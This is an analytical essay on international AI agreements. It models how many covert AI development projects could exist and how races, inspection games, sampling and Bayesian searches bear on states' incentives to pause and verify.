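Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The second figure is a less direct guide to how many chips a new developer needs, because it measures the cost of running an existing model and partly reflects falling chip prices.

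The table starts with a hidden stock of one million chips and a project that needs 100,000. It compares what happens if the number of chips needed falls sixfold each year with what happens if it halves each year.

| Years from now | Chips needed if requirements halve each year | Most projects | Chips needed if they fall sixfold each year | Most projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
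| 1 | 50,000 | 20 | 16,700 | 60 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 40 | 2,800 | 360 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 80 | 460 | 2,160 |

An agreement would probably slow this decline, since it would restrict the companies that find most of the improvements. How much would depend on how the agreement treated research. The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to publish their research, which would also help secret projects. It therefore wants most progress to come from adding chips, because secret projects can't copy a data centre the way they can copy a published idea.

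The rate at which chip requirements fall matters because small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them, but that their chances drop sharply below that size. A project that needs 100,000 chips now would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over three years if requirements halved each year, and in about 15 months if they fell sixfold each year.

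Hidden chips also wear out. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter suggested that most would break after about five years of use. If a fifth failed every year and the owners could not replace them, a million chips would fall to 512,000 after three years. That would roughly halve the numbers in the last row of the table, to about 40 projects at one rate and 1,100 at the other. The number of possible projects would still grow, but more slowly.

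For now, ordinary computers add little to the number of potential developers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world. But if algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, then in about four years a run 1,000 times smaller than today's frontier runs will be enough to match today's models.

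### What else a secret project needs

The chip supply sets only an upper limit on the number of hidden developers, and the other requirements probably keep the real number well below it. Money rules out many actors at the largest scale. In the Supermicro case, the servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and Epoch reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. With that markup, servers for 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $2.7 billion to $3.5 billion. Few organisations other than governments and large technology companies could spend that much in secret. Far more companies could afford a project with 10,000, which would cost about a tenth as much.

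A government might be able to power a project with 100,000 H100s covertly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that this many chips draw about 130 megawatts, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred. Newer chips need less power for the same performance, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's whole stock needs just over 10 gigawatts, or about 70 megawatts for every 100,000 H100-equivalents.

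Hiding a data center adds to its cost. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could run a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that this would be so slow and expensive that concealment would be the only reason to do it. Other ways of evading a treaty would probably be much easier.

Talent is harder to quantify. A secret project needs people who know how to train a frontier model. Most of them work for well-known companies, where colleagues might notice if several left at once without saying where they were going. A project needs fewer of these people if it uses published research or starts from a model that anyone can download.

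Each person who joins a secret project might expose it. If a project employs 200 people, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the project has an 18% chance of exposure each year. With ten such projects, the chance that at least one is exposed in a year is 86%. A government could lower these figures a great deal by threatening leakers' families, but a company would find that much harder. Even so, a government with a million hidden chips has good reason to put them all into one project, which would probably need far fewer than 2,000 people and would have ten times as much computing power as any of ten smaller ones.

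## How does the chance of an undetected developer change the incentive to hold back?

As the treaty example showed, hidden developers give a government a reason to race only if racing would protect it from them. The strength of that reason depends on how far a hidden developer could get while others pause and how much caution the government would give up by racing.

### What a race does to caution

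*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which caution slows a team down. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

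Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from making its own AI dangerous.

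Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

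Information raises the risk because some teams learn from it that they have a reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. With less enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but in this model the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

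Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then probably a strong team that did not need to take risks. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

The model assumes that everyone knows n, the number of teams. If teams are uncertain about n as well as about capabilities, and each is sure it has at least one rival, the same reasoning gives s = (μ/e) · E[1/n]. With μ = 2 and e = 1, teams that think n is equally likely to be two or ten choose a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If they knew n was exactly six, the risk would be 67%. The risk is also 67% if their beliefs are size-biased, meaning they weight the probability of each n in proportion to n, because the average of 1/n is then one-sixth.

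In this model, the possibility of a hidden player can cause harm even if that player doesn't exist. Suppose two governments know about each other and think there is a 30% chance of a third project, which would be as cautious as they are. Each lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 in response. If there is no third project, they have still created a 10% chance of disaster.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. Their parameter m measures how decisive the race is. When m is low, a state that is behind still has a good chance of winning, and when m is very high, the state with even the smallest lead wins. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises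 the chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if those capabilities are far apart and cut corners drastically if they are close. In the main example, openness is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

Players race when they suspect a rival, whether or not that rival exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of misjudging a rival with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, however, did not set off a race, because its rivals did not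 know how far it had got.

It is easy to extend their model to n players who know they are equally capable. With e again standing for enmity, each chooses

s = n/((n − 1) · m · e),

up to a maximum of 1. If m·e is 1 or less, nobody cuts corners however many rivals there are. With m at 2 and e at 0.9, two players take full precautions, three choose a safety level of 0.83, and a very large number choose about 0.56. A government that doesn't know how many rivals it has should therefore ask how much of a lead it could gain by cutting corners. If the answer is very little, the number hardly matters.

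These models assume that players race and describe only how carefully they do it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a state would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This result is less reassuring during a pause, when the leader has stopped advancing and a hidden project has its best chance of catching up.

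### One mistaken actor is enough

Restraint can fail even if every developer wants what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each take some step alone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. One actor who is too optimistic is enough for the step to happen. If each of N actors independently makes this mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

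1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of breaking restraint, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five actors and 64% with 20. The calculation is the same if their motive is greed or fear.

Uncertainty about the number of actors somewhat lowers the chance that at least one of them acts. If each actor independently has a 5% chance of acting, and there are equally likely to be 5 or 35 actors, the chance that somebody acts is 53%. With exactly 20 actors, which is the average, it would be 64%. If all 20 relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, it would be 5%.

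Bostrom and colleagues show that rational actors can correct for the curse without talking to each other, by acting only if the step looks good by a wide enough margin. In their example, the true value of a step and the errors in estimating it are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best margin is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. To choose the margin, an actor must know or guess how many others there are.

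Hidden players lead each actor to guess too low a number of players. Suppose four actors are considering a step whose true value is −1. If each acts on any positive estimate of that value, there is a 50% chance that at least one goes ahead. If each acts only when its estimate exceeds zero by the right margin for four actors, the chance falls to 9%. But if each has noticed only one of the others and uses the margin for two, the chance is 23%.

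Other remedies have similar problems. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among everyone able to act, but a project that nobody has detected will not be included. They also suggest that each actor imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result, which does not require knowing who the others are. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to the common belief that the unilateralist's curse applies to agents whether or not they are rational. The objection is fair, but an actor can avoid the curse only by reasoning rationally about the others, and a developer hiding from everyone may not be trying to do that.

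The curse also weakens the incentive to hold back. In the earlier trust dilemma, a government should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that all the others will. If it gives each of the others a 5% chance of racing, it should hold back when there are seven others and race when there are eight.

### The dispute over payoffs

The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs, which are in dispute. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be catastrophic, and the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home. Because of these dangers, the paper describes the race as a trust dilemma.

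In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did.) If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worthwhile when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so p only has to be at least one-ninth. This is why, according to the paper, verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

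With these payoffs, a hidden racer has to be very likely before it changes the decision. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its known rival will hold back, and that a hidden racer would do as much damage as the rival. The government should hold back unless the chance of a hidden racer is above about 88%. If holding back instead requires two-thirds confidence that no one will race, the limit falls to 26%.

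The numbers in the example are illustrative. *The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case in which the United States has reason to build. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. It therefore builds its own, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. If an agreement cut the risk from China to 2%, the United States should hold back only if the chance that a hidden third project succeeds is below about 8%. This assumes that building first would remove the danger from everyone else.

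On the opposing view, racing is dominant, meaning that a government does better by racing whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A hidden player then does not affect a government's choice in a single round, because the government would race anyway. A hidden player matters only once the parties use monitoring and the threat of retaliation to make restraint worthwhile, because it changes how much they gain by keeping the agreement.

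Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of AI chips with built-in verification, give a condition that covers both views. Let U be the value of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Let D be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first to defect goes on to win. Secret defection does not pay if

U · (1 − D) · W < 1.

If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as peace (U = 1.5) and a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster (D = 10%), the agreement is stable as long as the first to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, the limit falls to 56%. The two sides may therefore agree on the logic but differ in their estimates of U and D. Someone who thinks victory is worth little more than peace, or that a race would probably end badly, will see a trust dilemma, while someone who thinks victory is worth much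 more and a race is unlikely to end badly will see a temptation that only fast detection can overcome.

Aarne and Petrie's model has two players. Suppose a hidden third player has a 20% chance of success, which reduces the average value of the agreement from 1 to 0.8. If defecting protects against the third player, the limit on W falls from 74% to 59%. If the third player's success hurts everyone equally, the value of defecting also falls by 20% and the limit stays at 74%.

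### An agreement with a clock

Gan assumes that racing is the dominant strategy without an agreement, so any incentive to hold back must come from monitoring. The central idea is the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival secretly starts to advance. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding chips while they pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

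A shorter window requires closer monitoring. If inspectors find a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan sets the payoff at 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the detection probability reaches 32%, so m must be at least 0.383/w.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m in the example, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over an open race. The reduction from the required monitoring reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

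| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Responding takes one extra month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

In the second row, the limit comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. A cheat who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

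Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that computing power keep growing during the pause. The window would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new chips. The 32% figure is also a modest standard, since it makes cheating unprofitable on average but would let 68% of attempts succeed.

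A very dangerous race can make agreement harder in this model. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a completed 36-month pause. With those risks in place of the milder ones in the example, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to retaliate is not credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly and before the window becomes too short.

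An undetected third country would make cooperation end much sooner if the other two believed that getting ahead would protect them. Suppose the third has a 5% chance of succeeding during the pause, and its success would destroy everything the other two had preserved by cooperating. Keeping the agreement is then worth less, so cheating is more tempting and the countries will pay less for monitoring. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 9.4, and cooperation ends around month 9 instead of month 18.9. If the third country's chance of success is about 9% or higher, cooperation cannot start.

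If the third country's success would do equal harm whether the others paused, cheated or raced, even a 10% chance of success would instead let cooperation last slightly longer, until about month 20. That chance reduces what either country can expect to gain by cheating, but the two countries still save the full cost of racing by pausing.

### Would a covert project be too slow to matter?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a harder test because it lasts much longer. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. This works only if any covert project stays too slow to matter for years. The main reason to expect this is that a covert project would lack chips. The group estimates that China could hide at most about 1.4% of the world's AI computing power.

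Gan's equations suggest that such a small share may be less of a handicap than it sounds. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed, so a project with 1% of the leader's computing power does research a tenth as fast. Gan also assumes that a follower learns from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the gap between them each month. The table applies these equations to a hidden project that starts six months behind a paused leader and never adds chips.

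| Research computing power, compared with the leader's | Months to catch up if it learns from the leader | Months to catch up if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 15 | 39 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 72 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 160 |

Even the smallest project catches up well within a five-year pause if ideas spread, but it needs more than 13 years if they don't. The middle column is probably too pessimistic, because the equations assume that a project absorbs the leader's ideas at the same speed however few chips it has to test them. A project this small would also probably start more than six months behind. But the comparison shows that a shortage of chips alone doesn't make a covert project harmless if it can read the leader's research.

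A developer that secretly catches up may not do much harm. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, because it restarts on schedule with far more computing power. A covert project would matter sooner if it could use a temporary lead, for instance to attack its rivals' computer systems.

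Critics of Plan A worry more about new algorithms than about chips. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would make the research public, but this critic would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work and would keep Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories.

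Others replied that the plan already tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, so a small project could not achieve it. The commenter did not show where the number came from, and it greatly affects how many chips a small project would need. Suppose that algorithms would otherwise become six times more efficient each year. If a tenth of that progress, measured on a log scale, is available to small projects, they need about 2.4 times fewer chips after five years. If half of it is available, they need 88 times fewer.

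Another weakness of secrecy came up in the same discussion. If the two governments watched each other's researchers closely, both would learn about any very efficient algorithm, and each could then run it without the other knowing. Restricting research would keep out hidden players but give both governments the means to defect secretly. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad and wanted the restrictions mainly to gain time.

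A covert project would plausibly be too slow if it had few chips and had to make its own discoveries. That claim is much weaker for a government that hides chips while its scientists take part in the open programme. Such a government knows everything the leader knows, so the middle column may fit its case better.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend clear rules about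 escalation, openness about what happens inside data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can detect the project they are supposed to attack. Arnold, a critic of the proposal, objects that states cannot observe each other's AI projects well enough. If a state would gain as much from a successful bid as it would lose from sabotage, its rivals need at least a 50% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. Suppose they have a 70% chance of noticing the bid in time and, if they do, a 70% chance of sabotaging it successfully. Their chance of stopping it is then 49%, so the threat narrowly fails even though detection and sabotage each seem fairly reliable. If the project is hidden and they have only a 10% chance of noticing it, their chance of stopping it falls to 7%.

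*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about observation, expecting that a superintelligence project's energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would reveal it. This is reasonable for a project that needs enormous new data centres, but the paper concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. An algorithmic breakthrough inside an existing, declared data centre would also be invisible from outside.

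The paper is less optimistic about what states would do with the knowledge. It treats a pre-emptive attack as one of the main ways a race could lead to war between great powers, because a state might convince itself that a limited strike would stay limited. Poor observation increases that danger. Suppose one in ten suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and the warning signs appear in 80% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. A state that attacked whenever it saw the signs would hit a harmless project slightly more than half the time.

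Sabotage also helps the developers that are best hidden. If the United States and China each set the other's main project back by a year, they give an undetected third project an extra year to catch up. The threat of attack gives every developer a reason to use smaller, scattered and better-concealed sites, which could turn known rivals into hidden ones.

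## How much should a search that finds nothing reassure the parties?

A search that finds no hidden AI projects is reassuring only if it would probably have found any that existed. How much it reassures the parties also depends on how many projects they expected and whether anyone was trying to evade it.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a state's declaration as correct if everything on it is as the state describes, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Iraq's declarations before 1991 passed checks for correctness but were far from complete.

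Inspectors can check whether a state's declaration is correct by visiting the listed places and measuring what is there, but they have no list to work from when checking whether it is complete. If the IAEA has found no indications of diversion or undeclared work, it draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

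Even this limited conclusion is hard to reach. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA drew this "broader conclusion" for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide the verification of AI agreements into correctness, which means making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, and completeness, which means finding hidden chips. They found that the eight proposals they compared pay more attention to monitored chips, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as projects get smaller. The two tasks can overlap at a single site. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms,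 as well as inspecting suspicious places elsewhere.

### Sampling declared sites

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything on a declaration, so they check a random sample. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and inspectors visit 20. If one site is breaking the rules, they have a 20% chance of visiting it. If five are, the chance that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32,

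so they catch at least one 68% of the time. This assumes that a visit to a guilty site always exposes it.

The IAEA works backwards from the chance of failure it will accept. If there are N items, a cheat must falsify at least D of them, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing them all, the sample they need is about

n = N · (1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up. D depends on how much the cheat needs in total and how much each item holds. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 8,000 chips, and a government could divert at most 1,600 from any one data centre. It would have to cheat at five sites, and inspectors who wanted a 95% chance of catching it would visit 46 of the 100. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 1,600 chips, one site would be enough, and the inspectors would have to visit 95.

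These figures apply only to data centres on the list. Inspectors could visit all 100 listed sites, find no violations and still learn nothing about a 101st. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) warned that the inspected side may tamper with the set from which inspectors draw their sample. The simplest way to do this is to leave a site off the declaration.

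### Updating on hidden projects

To learn about undeclared sites, the parties have to search for them and then decide what the result means. Suppose the number of hidden projects is Poisson with mean m, and a search finds each one independently with probability d. The chance that there are n projects and the search misses them all is

e^(−m) · (m^n / n!) · (1 − d)^n.

Apart from a constant, this is the Poisson formula with m(1 − d) in place of m. So after a search that finds nothing, the number of hidden projects is still Poisson, but its mean has fallen to m(1 − d).

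If the parties expected two hidden projects and the search had a 90% chance of finding each, finding none lowers the expected number to 0.2 and raises the chance that there are no hidden projects from 14% to 82%. In the worked treaty, where each hidden project had a one-in-four chance of success and breaking out of the treaty removed the danger from those projects, this result would lower the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 59% to 25%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding each project, finding none would lower the expected number only to 1.8 and raise the chance of no hidden projects only to 17%.

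The mean number of missed projects would also be 0.2 if the search had found three projects. When the total is Poisson with a known mean, the number found carries no information about the number missed. But the parties are unlikely to know the mean number of projects that nobody has seen.

A common way to represent doubt about the mean is a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b and averages a/b. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 0.5, the average is 2, but the mean could easily be close to zero, and has a 14% chance of being above 4. After a search that finds k projects, Bayes' rule raises the shape to a + k and the rate to b + d. The expected number still hidden is then

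(1 − d) · (a + k) / (b + d).

The table compares the two cases for a search that finds each project with probability 0.5.

| Result of the search | Expected number still hidden, mean known | Chance of none, mean known | Expected number still hidden, mean uncertain | Chance of none, mean uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 2 | 14% | 2 | 33% |
| None found | 1 | 37% | 0.5 | 67% |
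| One found | 1 | 37% | 1 | 44% |
| Three found | 1 | 37% | 2 | 20% |
| Five found | 1 | 37% | 3 | 9% |

Finding nothing is more reassuring when the mean is uncertain, because it suggests that hidden projects were rare to begin with. Finding three suggests that they are common, so the parties expect as many to remain hidden as they expected before the search, and they are less confident that none is left.

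Similarly, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations they visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA (2025) concluded that these locations, and possibly others related to them, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The discoveries gave the agency reason to suspect that there were other locations it had not found.

Discoveries have the opposite effect when the parties have a short list of suspects. In the earlier pool of ten countries, each with a 0.3 chance of having a project, the same search leaves an average of 1.8 projects hidden if it finds none and 1.2 if it finds three, because three suspects are then accounted for. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same three discoveries if one has a list and the other doubts that anyone could write one.

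### Estimating what two sources missed

These calculations need a detection probability, which the parties may not know. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, estimates it by comparing two incomplete searches. Suppose satellite images reveal six hidden projects and informants reveal five, with three in common. The informants knew about three of the six projects that the satellites found, so they seem to find about half of all projects. If the five they found are half, there are ten in total. The two sources together found eight different projects, which leaves two unseen.

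The estimated total is the number on the first list times the number on the second, divided by the number on both. Public health researchers use the same method to count people. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths* matched official death records against a count based on news reports to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not make a project more or less likely to appear on the other. In practice, the lists often overlap more than they would if this were true. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of two medical samples that are both more likely to include severe cases. The extra overlap makes each list look more thorough than it is, so the estimate is too low.

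For AI projects, size could easily have this effect. Suppose there are five large projects and 20 small ones, and each source finds 80% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. On average, each source finds six projects, and 3.4 are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of about 11 projects when there are 25. This happens even if the two sources share no information, because the same projects are hard for both to find.

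*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to divide the population into similar groups and estimate each separately. Using the average counts, this correctly gives five large projects and 20 small ones. But a real search happens only once, and there is an 82% chance that the two lists would have no small project in common, in which case the formula would divide by zero.

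It is impossible to tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, although a third could easily miss what the first two missed. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This happens if two intelligence agencies divide up the world to avoid duplicating work, because they will then make few of the same discoveries.

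With numbers this small, matching errors matter too. If one of the three projects counted as shared was really two different projects, the estimate rises from ten projects with two unseen to 15 with six unseen.

### When the violator expects the inspector

A government that means to cheat will study the inspectors' plans, unlike the wild animals a biologist searches for. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this difference to separate inspection games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody tries to hide them.

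In the worked treaty with no hidden players, a government gets 10 for complying, 12 for cheating without an inspection and 2 for cheating during one. Suppose each inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 10 to it. If the inspector always inspected, the government would comply and the inspector would be wasting its money. If it never inspected, the government would cheat. So in equilibrium both choose at random. The inspector inspects 20% of the time, which, as before, is just enough to make the government indifferent between complying and cheating. The government cheats 10% of the time, so the expected gain from an inspection, 10% of 10, equals its cost of 1.

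Each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out. Doubling the penalty for being caught would halve the number of inspections, but the government would still cheat 10% of the time.

Dresher's model extends the game over several periods. The inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a case with two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The inspector gets 1 for catching the violation, −1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is none, and the other side gets the reverse. The table shows the inspector's expected payoff for each choice in the first period.

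| | Violator waits | Violator acts now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | 1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

A violator who waits through the first period can safely act in the second if the inspector has already used the only inspection. If the inspector has saved it, acting then would mean certain discovery, so the violator never acts.

Let p be the probability of inspecting in the first period. The inspector's expected payoff is 2p − 1 if the violator acts now and −p if the violator waits. These are equal when p is one-third, and a similar calculation shows that the violator should act now with probability one-third. The inspector then catches a violation one time in nine, a violation succeeds four times in nine, and no violation takes place four times in nine.

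The inspector finds nothing eight times in nine, and in half of those cases it has missed a violation. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of a violation only from 56% to 50%. If a capture mattered eight times as much to both sides as a successful violation, the violator would act much less often. The probability of a violation would then be 19% before the search and 18% after it found nothing, so almost all of the reassurance would come from knowing how much the violator had to lose.

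The inspector can do better by publicly committing to its odds of inspecting in advance. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same odds, and discovery hurts both sides, the other side acts legally as long as an inspection remains. In the two-period case, it then violates only if the inspector has used its inspection early, which happens a third of the time. Under a fixed annual quota of inspections, like those proposed for the nuclear test ban in 1963, a government can likewise wait until the inspections run out.

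Random inspections are also harder to carry out than to plan. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied a similar model to ticket checks in Munich. In equilibrium the fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city's treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

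Inspection games fit known players who defect in secret better than players nobody knows about, because the inspector needs to know whom to inspect and have some way to punish them. But hidden players can also study a search, and will put their projects where they expect it to be weakest. A detection rate measured on projects that nobody was trying to hide is therefore likely to be too high for hidden ones.

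### What can go wrong with the estimate

The most serious problem is that different searches may miss projects for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people, have a lower public profile, and are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Suppose each of three search methods finds half of all projects. If the methods miss projects independently, together they find 87.5%, and finding nothing lowers the mean number of projects from 2 to 0.25. If all three find the same large projects and miss the same small ones, together they still find only half, and the mean falls to 1.

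The parties may also be unsure how good the whole search is. Suppose they expect two projects and think it equally likely that the search finds 90% of them or only 10%. Finding nothing is about five times as likely with the poor search, so it is mainly evidence that the search was poor. They should still expect about 1.5 hidden projects, compared with 1 if they knew that the search finds half. It would help to test the search on small data centres whose locations somebody already knows, provided those sites are as well hidden as the real targets.

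Even a search that everyone trusts does not settle a dispute about how many projects there were to begin with. In the Poisson case, finding nothing multiplies each government's expected number of hidden projects by the same factor. If one government expected five and another expected 0.5, a search with a 90% detection probability that finds nothing leaves them expecting 0.5 and 0.05. In the worked treaty, a government that thinks racing is worth 9 and would protect it should give up restraint once it expects more than about 0.42 hidden projects, so the first government would still leave and the second would stay. Another search of the same quality that also found nothing could bring the first below the limit, but only if it was not prone to missing the same projects.

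Some of the best evidence may be secret. A government that learns about a project from a spy could lose the spy by reporting it. The IAEA accepts information that states have collected about each other and has rules to keep it confidential, but states choose whether to provide it. Suppose a partner has a 50% chance of learning about each hidden project and would report only half of those it learned about. Its silence should then reassure the others no more than a search with a 25% chance of detecting each project, which lowers the mean number of hidden projects from 2 to 1.5.

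Secrecy also makes capture-recapture harder, because two governments cannot easily count the projects they have both found without comparing their lists. A government that wants to leave the treaty can also claim to have evidence of a hidden project but say it cannot share that evidence. Its partners would have good reason to doubt the claim even if it were true.

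## Which measures could find or rule out undeclared AI development?

No existing measure could rule out a small secret project, but several could make a large one hard to hide. Tracking new chips limits how many more hidden players can appear, and comparing declarations with sales records reduces the number of chips that hidden players could already have. Satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can help find projects that these measures miss. Monitoring declared sites can help detect hidden defectors, who may cheat at those sites.

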